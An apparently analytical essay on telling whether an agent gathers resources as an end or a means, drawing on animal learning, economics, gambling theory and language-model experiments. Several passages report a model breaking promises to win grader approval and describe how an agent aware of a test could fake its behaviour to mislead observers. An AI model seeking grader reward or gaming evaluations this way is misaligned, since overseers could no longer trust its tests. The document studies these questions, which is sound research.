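An experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in 1998 suggests a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Rats learned to press two levers for food pellets, earning either 120 or 360 rewards on each. The experimenters then gave them free sugar solution from time to time, but pressing one of the levers now delayed it. Rats with less training pressed that lever less, while rats with more training kept pressing both levers equally.

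The observer could do the same with energy. After making energy useless for monuments, the observer could make the agent's usual collectors lose more energy than they gain. An agent that wants energy for its own sake should stop building them, while one that gathers it out of habit may continue. The observer could also offer a better way of gathering energy that the agent has never practised. The table shows what each agent should do in the simplest case, when energy is already useless for its original purpose.

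| What drives the gathering | Nothing else changes | Usual collectors start losing energy | A new way of gathering appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for monuments | stops | stops | ignores it |
| Desire for energy itself | continues | stops | adopts it |
| Habit | continues | continues | ignores it |

An agent can persist for reasons other than desire or habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. They made half the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less but the first just as much. In a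 second experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again after being ill.

So the effect of devaluation can be weaker on acts further from the reward. Gathering resources is often a long way from the final goal, and building a collector to help make a monument in year 1000 is very far from it. An agent that learns like these rats might stop cutting stone as soon as stone became worthless, but keep building collectors until it had tried to use the energy and found it useless. A planner that works out the consequences of news could stop without trying the energy first. The observer should therefore give the agent a chance to find out for itself that energy is no longer useful before treating persistence as a sign of terminal value.

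### Money as a tool and as a drug

People's interest in money raises the same question. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) ask why money motivates people so strongly when it has no biological value of its own. Their Tool Theory holds that people want money for the biologically useful things it can get them. Their Drug Theory is a metaphor that likens money to psychoactive drugs, which act on the brain as natural rewards do but without their benefits. Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory cannot explain everything people do with money, and that adding Drug Theory explains the rest. They suggest that money exploits human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

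The two theories predict different results for a devaluation test. If money is only a tool, banknotes that no shop or bank will accept should lose their appeal once people have got used to the change. If money is also a drug, some of the appeal should remain. But people might want the notes only for the feeling they get from having them, just as a drug user might want the powder only for the high. The notes would then still be a means to something the test had not removed. Before declaring a resource useless, an observer has to consider uses of this kind, along with the status and sense of security that a large hoard can bring.

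Some commentators on the article thought the contrast too blunt. Ross and Spurrett (2006) argue that it is of little use for understanding money, because its results are ambiguous even for sex, food and drugs. They add that problem gamblers seem literally to have the motives of drug addicts. Sanabria (2006) welcomes the distinction but thinks conditioning explains why people want money more clearly than instincts do. That is closer to Mill's account, in which money becomes desirable through its long association with what it buys.

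Ainslie (2006), in *What good are facts?*, agrees that money clearly has an emotional value beyond the goods it can buy, and treats it as one example of people valuing things that are not means to anything else. Walsh (2006) objects that the two theories leave no room for a rational person to value money except as a means. Walsh is concerned with whether such attitudes can be justified. A devaluation test cannot settle this, because a person who went on wanting useless banknotes would behave the same way with or without good reasons.

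### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on a language model by changing its environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to collect a key first, which it did in every run.

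When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route to the goal, 75% went towards the key. A third kind of maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. An agent with no interest in keys would take that route about half the time, but the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It then reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key, 71.4% of the time compared with 75.5%.

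Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that it does not always suppress this association when its instructions make the key irrelevant. The agent described earlier came to want keys while learning to open chests with them, but this model had no training on the mazes, so any association must have come from its general training.

This is far from showing that the model values keys for their own sake. Removing the door cut the pickup rate from 100% to 17%, so most of the model's interest in the key depended on its use. The model could still have a slight but steady desire for keys, because even a small detour might outweigh it. But when two routes were equally short, picking up the key added no distance, so a competent agent with even a slight desire for keys should have taken it nearly every time. The model took it about two times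 in three, which looks more like the key sometimes distracting it than like a steady desire.

The model was not fully competent, and some of its detours may have been mistakes. In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. To tell association from desire, an experimenter could call the key by an unfamiliar name while explaining that it is the same object, or offer the model several useless keys with a small penalty for taking each one. A model that wanted the objects should still collect them under the new name, but one following an association with the word should stop.

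### Changing only what a model believes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the belief version on several language models. They wanted to know whether the models do what users and developers want, or whatever the models think will score well with the grader, the automated process that marks their work in training. Both motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, as with the two energy-gatherers. An agent can't store approval, but the method would also work for resources that it can store.

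The researchers made two copies of each model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials, a model told only that the grader liked a certain style of code might have assumed that users liked it too and adopted it for their sake.

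To check the method, the researchers trained each model to please a known party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking its promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version seems to have broken promises largely to get the grader's approval, since it rarely broke them when doing so wouldn't earn that approval. The leadership's supposed preference changed at the same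 time, so the gap measures which party the model sides with, not the effect of the grader alone.

A small gap would have been harder to interpret, because the models did not always recall the implanted beliefs while working on a task, and a belief they didn't recall couldn't change what they did. A test of this kind should check that the agent recalls the relevant belief when it acts, just as the rat experiments checked that the animals had come to dislike the food.

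Højmark and colleagues say that their test does not separate models that want approval as an end from models that want it as a means, for example to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Separating them would take a second devaluation, in which an experimenter convinces the model that a grader is still marking its work but that the marks will not affect its training, its future or anything else it cares about. A model that wanted approval as a means would then have no reason to seek it, while one that wanted it as an end would keep seeking it.

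### Doubt and pretence

An instrumental accumulator will fail the test if it doubts the devaluation is permanent. Suppose the quarries close, but the builder thinks there is a 5% chance they will reopen before it starts to build. If 100 more units of energy would be enough for 100 monuments once the quarries reopened, those units are still worth 5 monuments on average. The builder should keep gathering them as long as this means giving up less than 5 monuments' worth of carving by hand. It will appear to want energy for its own sake if the observer assumes it believes the closure is permanent.

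Doubts like this are reasonable for an agent with centuries to wait, since quarries can reopen and someone may discover another way to build. No announcement is likely to convince the builder that the chance of building again is zero, but the observer could vary how convincing the news is. If the builder comes to think the chance is 1%, the same energy is worth only 1 monument, and the builder should be willing to sacrifice less to gather it than before. A terminal accumulator's willingness to gather should not depend on that chance.

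Agents that recognise the test are harder to tell apart. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in a model's instructions, some models treated it as a trap. One did what users wanted because it thought the graders would really reward that, so it behaved like a model that cared about users while still pursuing approval. Partly for this reason, the researchers instead trained models to believe that graders had particular preferences. They found no clear cases of a model doubting these beliefs, but the method requires access to the agent's training, which an observer in year 500 would not have.

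Agents that see through the test could even reverse its result. A builder that knows the quarries are still open has no reason to stop gathering, so it looks like a terminal accumulator. A terminal accumulator that knows the observer is watching might stop for a while to look like a builder, if it expects the observer to leave it more energy afterwards. It would lose little by not gathering for one year out of a thousand, so a short test is easy to fake. It would have to give up more to fake a longer test, but a longer test also gives the builder more time to visit the quarries and find them open.

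## Whether the agent ever has enough

An observer could also leave energy as useful as it is and see whether the agent stops gathering it. This is the oldest proposal for telling the two motives apart, and it comes from Book I of Aristotle's *Politics*, which describes two ways of getting wealth. The first is part of running a household and provides the stores that a household or city lives on. It has a limit, because this wealth is a set of tools, and no craft needs tools of unlimited size or number. The second aims at money itself and has no limit. Every craft pursues its end as far as it can, as medicine does with health, and only the end limits the means, so someone who makes money the end has no limit on how much they want.

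According to Meikle, a scholar of Aristotle's economic thought, Aristotle is mainly criticizing the aim of getting wealth in the form of money, not trade itself. People can pursue that aim in many ways besides trading. Aristotle complains, for example, that some people turn generalship and medicine into ways of getting rich.

This proposal about motives makes a prediction that an observer could check. An instrumental accumulator should have a satiation point, a stock of resources beyond which it stops trying to gain more, and a terminal accumulator should have none. Neither part of the prediction holds in general. Aristotle gives a counterexample to the first part. Some people want unlimited bodily pleasures, which seem to depend on property, so they never have enough money even though they want it only as a means.

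### Means without a limit

An agent that wants resources as a means can have enough of them only if its end is limited. A mason who has ten blocks to cut needs a few chisels, and a hundred more would get in the way. But the monument-builder wants a monument as large as its energy allows, so every extra unit of energy is useful to it, and it keeps gathering until the date it starts to build.

An agent with a goal of fixed size may still never have enough resources, because more can keep raising its chance of success. Suppose a builder wants one monument of a set size, and with w units of energy its chance of success is 1 − exp(−w/10). That chance is 63% with 10 units and 99.3% with 50, but no amount of energy makes success certain. Similarly, Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips can keep using resources to raise the chance that it has met its goal.

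Whether this builder ever stops gathering depends on how much gathering lowers its chance of success. Suppose each unit it gathers lowers that chance by 0.001, perhaps because it has less time left to practise masonry. The next unit also adds about exp(−w/10)/10 to the chance of success, which is 0.1 when the store is empty and shrinks as the store fills. The builder should stop when this gain has fallen to 0.001, which happens when exp(−w/10) = 0.01, so w = 10 × ln 100, or about 46 units. If gathering doesn't lower its chance of success at all, every further unit raises that chance and the builder never stops.

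An agent need not build up a very large store even when gathering barely lowers its chance of success. If each unit lowered that chance by only a millionth, the same builder would stop near 115 units, two and a half times as many as before, because in this formula the chance of failure falls quickly as energy is added. If the chance of failure were instead 10/(10 + w), which falls much more slowly, the builder would stop at 90 units with the original loss per unit and at about 3,150 with the smaller one. An agent with a modest goal could therefore gather a very large store if each unit took little from its chance of success and its chance of failure fell this slowly.

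### Ends with a limit

An agent that wants a resource as an end may still stop gathering it at some point, although Aristotle assumes that anyone who wants money as an end wants as much of it as possible. An agent could want exactly 50 units of energy for their own sake and lose interest once it had them. Or its utility could be bounded, meaning that it never rises above some ceiling however much energy the agent holds. If holding w units gives a utility of 1 − exp(−w/10), the ceiling is 1, and an agent that loses 0.001 of utility for each unit it gathers stops near 46 units, as the builder does.

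A ceiling on utility doesn't by itself make an agent stop gathering resources. A terminal accumulator whose utility approaches 1 but never reaches it would carry on forever if gathering didn't reduce its utility, since each unit would still bring it slightly closer to 1. An agent can also stop without a ceiling. If a terminal accumulator gets utility √w from having w units, more units always add utility, but if gathering each one reduces its utility by 0.05, it stops at 100 units.

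An agent reaches its satiation point when another unit of a resource is no longer worth what gathering it uses up, and it keeps gathering until then. An agent may stop or continue whether it wants the resource as an end or as a means, so an observer who knows only the satiation point can tell how much the agent wants but not why it wants it.

### Moving the stopping point

The observer can learn more by changing the size of the goal and seeing whether the stopping point moves. For example, if the builder works for a client, the client could ask for a monument half as large. The table compares the builder that wants one monument with the terminal accumulator whose utility is 1 − exp(−w/10). In every row except the second, gathering a unit carries a penalty of 0.001, which is subtracted from the builder's probability of success or from the terminal accumulator's utility.

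| Change | Builder stops near | Terminal accumulator stops near |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 |
| Gathering costs a tenth as much | 69 | 69 |
| The monument needs half the energy | 26 | 46 |
| The monument needs twice the energy | 78 | 46 |
| The monument needs 100 times the energy | 0 | 46 |

Making energy easier to gather changes both agents' gathering by the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish their motives. Changing the monument's size affects only the builder. A somewhat larger monument makes the builder gather more, but if the monument needs 100 times the energy, each unit adds at most 0.001 to the chance of success, so the builder never starts gathering.

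The direction also depends on the kind of goal. Suppose the builder that wants as many monuments as possible can make √w of them with w units of energy, and gathering each unit takes time in which it could have carved 0.05 of a monument by hand. It stops at 100 units. If building with energy then takes twice as much of it, the builder stops at 50. An observer who doesn't know the exact goal should therefore look for a change in either direction. Doubling the energy needed for building did not affect this builder's gambles in the earlier example, but it does affect when the builder stops, because the same energy now produces fewer monuments while an hour of carving produces as many as before. The stopping point can therefore show that an agent's pursuit of resources depends on their usefulness when its choices between gambles would not.

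An observer can't see an agent's stopping point until the agent reaches it, and in year 500 both agents may be far short of theirs. The observer could give them energy so that they get there sooner. As with the gambles, a builder that follows an old target without recalculating will look like a terminal accumulator. Making the agent recalculate how much it needs would help, and experiments on people suggest that this can make a large difference.

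### People who earn more than they can use

In ordinary life it is hard to say when someone has earned too much, because leftover money might go to emergencies, retirement or heirs. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) removed those uses. Participants had five minutes to earn chocolates and then five minutes to eat them, and they knew beforehand that they would have to leave any uneaten chocolates behind. While earning, they could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Participants' only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible during the experiment, according to the procedure reproduced in a blog post by Bownds (2013).

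Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The most common answer was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

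A high earner who wanted four chocolates could have stopped after 80 noises and listened to music instead. Going by the averages, high earners sat through about 215 noises and low earners about 300, a small difference given that high earners got six times as much per noise. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people work about the same amount whatever they earn, and stop when they are tired instead of when they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation. In this experiment, the point at which participants stopped seems to be better evidence of their stamina than of how much chocolate they wanted.

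A second experiment is evidence against the idea that participants had come to want the chocolates for their own sake, as Mill's miser wants money. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all the jokes they had earned then appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many could not read them properly. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Chicago Booth Review reports that participants earned 11.3 jokes when left to themselves, but only 6.9 when the researchers first asked them to think about how many they wanted. Those who had thought about it were also happier. Someone who wanted to own jokes, whether or not they could read them, would have had no reason to earn fewer after being asked to think about it.

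Participants did not simply enjoy pressing the key, either. In another study, the researchers told some participants who had earned 12 chocolates that they could earn no more but could keep listening to the noise. The Association for Psychological Science reports that these participants listened to fewer noises than those without a cap and rated themselves as happier.

The best explanation seems to be that people brought a rule like "earn while you can" into the laboratory and followed it without checking what the earnings were for. The rule resembles the heavily trained rats' habit of pressing a lever, except that these people had never practised the task. Reminders of money may strengthen it. *Mind over money* (2026), a set of three follow-up studies, found that such reminders made people overearn more, but had less influence on people who had just done eight minutes of guided mindfulness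 meditation.

Hsee does not claim that the chocolate results apply directly to real life, where people can keep what they earn and have much longer to think about it. But the experiments are a reason for an observer to be careful with agents that plan imperfectly, because such an agent may gather far more than its goal requires without valuing the surplus at all.

### Why the rich keep saving

Economists have asked a similar question about the very rich. In the standard life-cycle model, people save while they work to pay for their own consumption later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that this model cannot account for the wealth of the richest American households. Even simulated savers who care about the future as much as the present end up with far less wealth than the richest 1% hold. In the model, the richest savers also run down their wealth quite fast by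 about age 80, but surveys show no noticeable decline among real households in the top 1%.

Someone who saves only for their own consumption should find annuities attractive, since an annuity pays an income for life and leaves nothing unspent at death. Carroll calculated that the average household over 65 had about 55% of its wealth in this form, counting state pensions and the value of its home, while the richest 1% had only 10%. Carroll treats this as only suggestive, because annuity markets are imperfect and a saver facing a huge medical bill would need money all at once.

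Few of the rich say they are saving for their children, which is another possible explanation. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest 1% gave leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Wealthy old people without children also don't seem to spend their money any faster than those with children. In surveys from 1992 and 1995, essentially none of those without children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of those with children. The surveys included too few childless households to estimate reliably how their wealth changed with age.

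In Carroll's preferred model, people get utility from both consumption and wealth, but their desire for consumption fades faster. In one version, a person with lifetime wealth of 1 unit consumes it all, a person with 5 units consumes 2 and keeps 3, and a person with 109 units consumes 10 and keeps 99. The richest person keeps so much because they have nearly had enough of consumption but still have some use for wealth, not because they are unusually greedy. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021) point out in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* that economists now often include wealth in their models of what people want.

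This looks like Aristotle's unlimited pursuit of money, but Carroll does not infer that the rich want wealth for its own sake. They might want status, power, proof that they are good at their jobs, or the means to endow a university. Any of these motives would have practically the same effect on saving, and in each case wealth would be a means to something with no obvious limit.

Carroll quotes a historian who says Andrew Carnegie vowed to retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, but then kept accumulating more. Carnegie later gave away over 90% of his fortune. Someone who watched him pass his own stopping point could easily have mistaken him for a miser.

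#### Emergencies and heirs

Even when a resource has only two likely uses, it may be impossible to tell from the size of an agent's stock which use the agent intends. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002), in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, compare savings to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and usually bring home uncashed. A dollar saved for an emergency will go to the heirs if the emergency never comes, so it serves both purposes from the start.

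Their model follows a household through two thirty-year periods. When the household is uncertain only about how long it will live, and doesn't care about leaving money to heirs, it saves 10% of its income while young. Adding uncertainty about earnings and medical bills raises this to 14.0%. Adding a desire to leave money to heirs raises it only to 15.2%, even though that desire alone would be strong enough to produce bequests of six times annual earnings. The household is already saving for bad outcomes, and if they don't happen, it has plenty left to pass on.

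This also affects the devaluation test. Dynan and colleagues expect that if a confiscatory tax removed the desire to leave bequests, most households would save only slightly less. These households might care a great deal about their heirs but have a second reason to hold nearly the same amount, so an observer who saw the small response could wrongly conclude that they had never cared.

The same argument weakens Carroll's evidence from what the rich say. In a 1998 survey that Dynan and colleagues examined, close to half of households thought it important to leave an inheritance, but only 8% mentioned their estate or children as a reason for saving. These answers are consistent if people value bequests but would save almost as much if they didn't. So heirs may matter to rich people even though few mention them.

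*The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, working paper 2007, published 2011) tried to separate two motives for saving in retirement by asking people about hypothetical choices. Retired people who spend slowly may be saving for heirs or for nursing care, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. A semi-private room in an American nursing home cost an average of $66,800 a year in 2006. Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, pays for those who have run out, but some people strongly dislike the idea of depending on it. A useful survey question describes a situation in which the two motives would lead to different choices. For example, it might ask people to divide a sum between better care for themselves and money for their children, with no dollar able to serve both purposes.

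When they included the survey answers, Ameriks and colleagues estimated that the desire to leave bequests was more common than economists had believed and extended well into the middle class. They also found that people without children were more averse to Medicaid than people with children. This could explain why the two groups spend at similar rates, with childless people saving more for their own care and parents saving more for their heirs. But aversion to Medicaid doesn't make the life-cycle model fit Carroll's richest households, since people that wealthy will probably never need Medicaid.

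Watching people spend may not settle the matter either. Ameriks and colleagues point out that someone who saved for their children may have to spend the money on care, and someone who saved for care may die early and leave the money to their children. How a resource is finally used can depend on luck as well as on what the agent wanted it for. Hypothetical questions avoid this problem but depend on honest answers, which the observer in year 500 has no reason to expect. The observer would have to create real choices in which energy kept for one purpose could not also serve another.

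### Keys, chests and cheap preferences

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, first posted in 2021) ran the keys-and-chests experiment that Thorstad retells. In effect, they changed the size of the goal and checked whether the agent's demand for resources changed with it. They trained a small neural network to play a maze game in which each key could open only one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the agent never had a reason to stop collecting them.

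The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have stopped collecting them once it had one for each chest. This agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

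Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they allow that other objectives might explain its behaviour equally well. A fixed rule of heading for any visible key would have worked throughout training and would produce much the same result, without the agent wanting a large stock of keys. A similar doubt applies to the language model that picked up useless keys in a maze.

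More varied training might have taught the agent when to stop. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin that earned the reward always lay at the far end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. They did not report an equivalent test for keys, in which some training mazes would have more keys than chests. Without such mazes, nothing in training teaches an agent to stop once it has enough keys, even if its designers intend it to.

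Some proposals for managing AI systems depend on there being a point at which the system has enough. In 2026 Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggested that developers should give an AI system the things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score from the grader that marks its work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. A system that already had the score it wanted would gain little by cheating or seizing power to get it. This works only if the system regards some score as enough. Redwood Research notes that reward is no longer easy to provide if the system wants it for the long-term power it brings. A system might therefore be satisfied if it wanted high scores as an end, but not if it wanted them as a means to power, which is the opposite of what Aristotle would predict.

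## Taking risks when the goal is near

An agent that needs a fixed amount of a resource has reason to take more or less risk as its prospects change, and an observer may see this well before the agent stops gathering. Suppose a monument takes 100 units of energy and is worthless unless finished. A builder with 80 units and no time to gather more gains nothing by keeping them, so it should stake them all on even a 10% chance of reaching 100. Once it has 100 units, it should turn down a 99% chance of doubling them if the other 1% would leave it with nothing, because it has no use for a second 100. A terminal accumulator whose utility from w units is √w would refuse the first gamble and accept the second, because it values each extra unit slightly less than the one before, with no jump in utility at 100.

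The change comes from the threshold, and not every goal of fixed size has one. The builder whose chance of success was 1 − exp(−w/10) also wanted only one monument, but each unit of energy raised its chance by less than the unit before, so it would never take a gamble that loses energy on average, however little energy it had.

### Betting against the odds

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the best way to gamble to reach a fixed sum in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In their story, as Shepp (2009) retells it, the mafia will kill a gambler who doesn't repay a debt, and the gambler can only raise the money at a casino where the odds favour the house.

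Suppose an agent has 50 units of energy, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.4. If it stakes everything on one bet, it succeeds with probability 0.4. It could instead bet one unit at a time until it either has 100 units or runs out. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q the chance of losing it, and P(i) the chance of success with i units. The next bet leads to i + 1 units or i − 1 units, so

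P(i) = p·P(i + 1) + q·P(i − 1)

It follows that each extra unit adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. Adding these steps up, from no chance with 0 units to certainty with N, gives

P(i) = ((q/p)^i − 1) / ((q/p)^N − 1)

Here q/p is 1.5, i is 50 and N is 100, so the chance is 1/(1 + 1.5^50), or about 1.6 in a billion. Small bets work this badly because the agent loses 0.2 units per bet on average. It would have to stay lucky over a long run of bets to gain 50 units, and it usually loses everything after about 250 bets. One large bet exposes it to the bad odds only once.

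Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable. In bold play, the agent stakes everything it has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is smaller. The table gives the agent's chances of reaching a target of 100.

| Units held | Stake in bold play | Chance with bold play | Chance with one-unit bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 16% | 6 in 100 trillion |
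| 50 | 50 | 40% | 1.6 in a billion |
| 75 | 25 | 64% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99 | 1 | 96% | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The stakes grow until the agent is halfway to its target, then shrink, and the agent stops betting at 100. An observer shouldn't expect to see exactly these stakes, since Shepp notes that other strategies can do equally well.

When the odds are favourable, the agent should instead bet one unit at a time until it reaches the target, according to a proof by Ross cited in *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*. An agent that starts with 50 units and wins each bet with probability 0.6 then fails to reach the target about 1.6 times in a billion.

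By contrast, a terminal accumulator with a utility of √w refuses every bet in the casino where the chance of winning is 0.4, even if it has only 50 units of energy. Where the chance is 0.6, it stakes 5/13 (about 38%) of its energy on each bet and continues to do so after it passes 100 units.

Virtual Laboratories' *Bold Play* points out that bold play depends on the ratio of the agent's stock to its target. An agent with 500 units that needs 1,000 has the same 40% chance of reaching its target as before and stakes the same share of its stock. An observer who doubled both the builder's energy and the size of its monument would therefore learn nothing new from its bets.

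### A target with a deadline

Most agents that need a certain amount also need it by a certain time. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that gives an investor the best chance of having a given sum on a given date. The investor can move money between a safe asset and risky ones at any moment. Once it has enough to reach the target by that date with the safe asset alone, it takes no more risk. Until then, it holds a risky position that depends on how far short it is and how much time is left. This is the position a bank would hold to hedge a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise.

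For example, suppose the safe asset pays no interest, the target is 100, and the risky asset's price varies by about 20% a year. An investor with 50 and sixteen years to go should put nearly all of it in the risky asset. With four years to go, it should borrow enough to hold 100 worth of the risky asset, and with one year to go, it should borrow enough to hold 200 worth. If it had 90 with four years to go, it should hold 44 worth, and if it had 99, about 7.

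Whether an agent is near its goal depends on what it expects to have as well as what it has now. If the monument-builder has 50 units in year 500 and can safely double them by year 1000, it is sure of the 100 it needs and should avoid all risk. An observer who knew only that it was halfway to its target might expect it to gamble.

A target that keeps rising gives an agent a reason to hurry. Chen and colleagues (2005) discuss a gambler whose target grows with inflation. Bold play is still best for unfavourable even-money bets, but it isn't always best at other odds.

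Browne's investor cares only about whether it reaches the target. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends the result to investors that also care how far they fall short. Caring about the shortfall can remove the reason to gamble. In the casino with a 0.4 chance of winning, an agent that has 50 and needs 100 falls short by 50 if it doesn't bet, and by 60 on average if it stakes everything, so it should not bet if it wants the smallest average shortfall. A builder that could make do with half a monument might reason this way, so an instrumental accumulator with a definite target may never gamble to reach it.

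### Birds that expect to starve

Small birds in winter can't feed at night, so they need enough energy by dusk to survive until morning. Houston and Rosenström's *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (2023) describes a model of this problem that Stephens published in 1981. A bird chooses between two food sources that provide the same amount on average, but one varies more. According to what became known as the energy-budget rule, the bird should choose the more variable source if the average would leave it short at dusk, and the steadier one otherwise.

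Suppose a bird needs 100 units to survive and expects 90 from either of two sources. If the standard deviation of its total is 5 units at the steadier source and 20 at the other, its chance of surviving is 2% at the steadier source and 31% at the more variable one, so it should choose the more variable one. If it expects 110 units, the chances are 98% and 69%, so it should choose the steadier source.

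Caraco and colleagues ran the first direct test in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred a constant amount of food when they could expect to get enough for the day, and a variable amount when they could not. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) then tested four dark-eyed juncos, a related species, in more detail. A junco in an aviary at 10 °C ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. It ate 163 in the first hour and a half, so it needed 602 more.

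Caraco then took the food away for one, two or four hours and fed the bird at a set rate, so that it could expect more than enough, about enough or too little food by the end of the day. In each test the bird visited two feeding stations to learn what they offered, then chose between them 25 times. For example, one station might always provide two seeds, while the other provided none or four with equal probability. Caraco counted it as a preference if the bird chose one station at least 18 times.

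| Seeds the bird could expect (602 needed) | Tests | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 585 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 270 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The results fit the rule well, but the birds probably weren't working out their chances of survival. The variable station never provided more than twice the constant amount, so a bird that expected 270 seeds could have got at most 540. By Caraco's figures, neither station could have met the bird's needs. The juncos may simply tend to prefer variable food when food is scarce, which would help them on days when the shortfall is smaller.

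Most later experiments did not find the switch. According to Houston and Rosenström, Kacelnik and El Mouden's 2013 review found it in only 10 of 35 studies. Kacelnik and El Mouden also found that failures had become more common over time, and suspected that the published record was already biased towards successes. They argued that even the early experiments gave little reason to expect the switch, because the theory assumed that animals knew all the probabilities, when they had to learn them.

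Houston and Rosenström add that experimenters may have derived the wrong predictions, because an animal's behaviour evolved in a more complicated environment than a laboratory. They also point out that rats and monkeys often abandon the variable food after a loss. An animal following the rule would never do this, because if it needs a lucky result and doesn't get one, it is even further behind.

The rule is also too simple for animals that need energy for more than one thing. Suppose an animal needs 4 units to survive and 8 to reproduce as well, and that survival is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. A guaranteed 6 units is then worth 5, an even chance of 4 or 8 units is worth 6 on average, and an even chance of 0 or 12 is worth 3.5. The animal should therefore prefer the gamble with moderate variation. Rufous hummingbirds did prefer moderate variation in one experiment. Similarly,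 an accumulator saving for several projects may have several thresholds and no single point at which it turns cautious.

### Targets that nobody needs to reach

A junco that misses its target may die, but people can care about a target even when nothing depends on it. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that people measure success and failure from their goals, in the way that prospect theory describes. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, retells one of Heath and colleagues' examples. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups, and one day each does 35 before stopping, exhausted. Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39, so Sally has succeeded and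 Trish has failed.

Prospect theory also holds that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before, which encourages people to take risks when they are short of a goal. If being 20 units short feels less than twice as bad as being 10 short, then an even chance of being 20 short or exactly on target feels better than being 10 short for certain. Above the goal, the same pattern makes people cautious, because being 20 units over feels less than twice as good as being 10 over.

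In an example from *Attitudes toward success and failure* (2026), x is an outcome's distance from the agent's target, negative if the outcome falls short. The agent's utility is x/2 if it meets or beats the target and −ln(1 − x) if it falls short. In the first choice, a gamble leaves the agent one unit over with probability 3/4 and one unit short with probability 1/4. The gamble's expected utility is 0.202, so the agent prefers to get the gamble's average outcome for certain, which is half a unit over and has a utility of 0.250. In the second choice, the probabilities are reversed. The agent now gambles, because the gamble's expected utility is −0.395 and the utility of being half a unit short for certain is −0.405.

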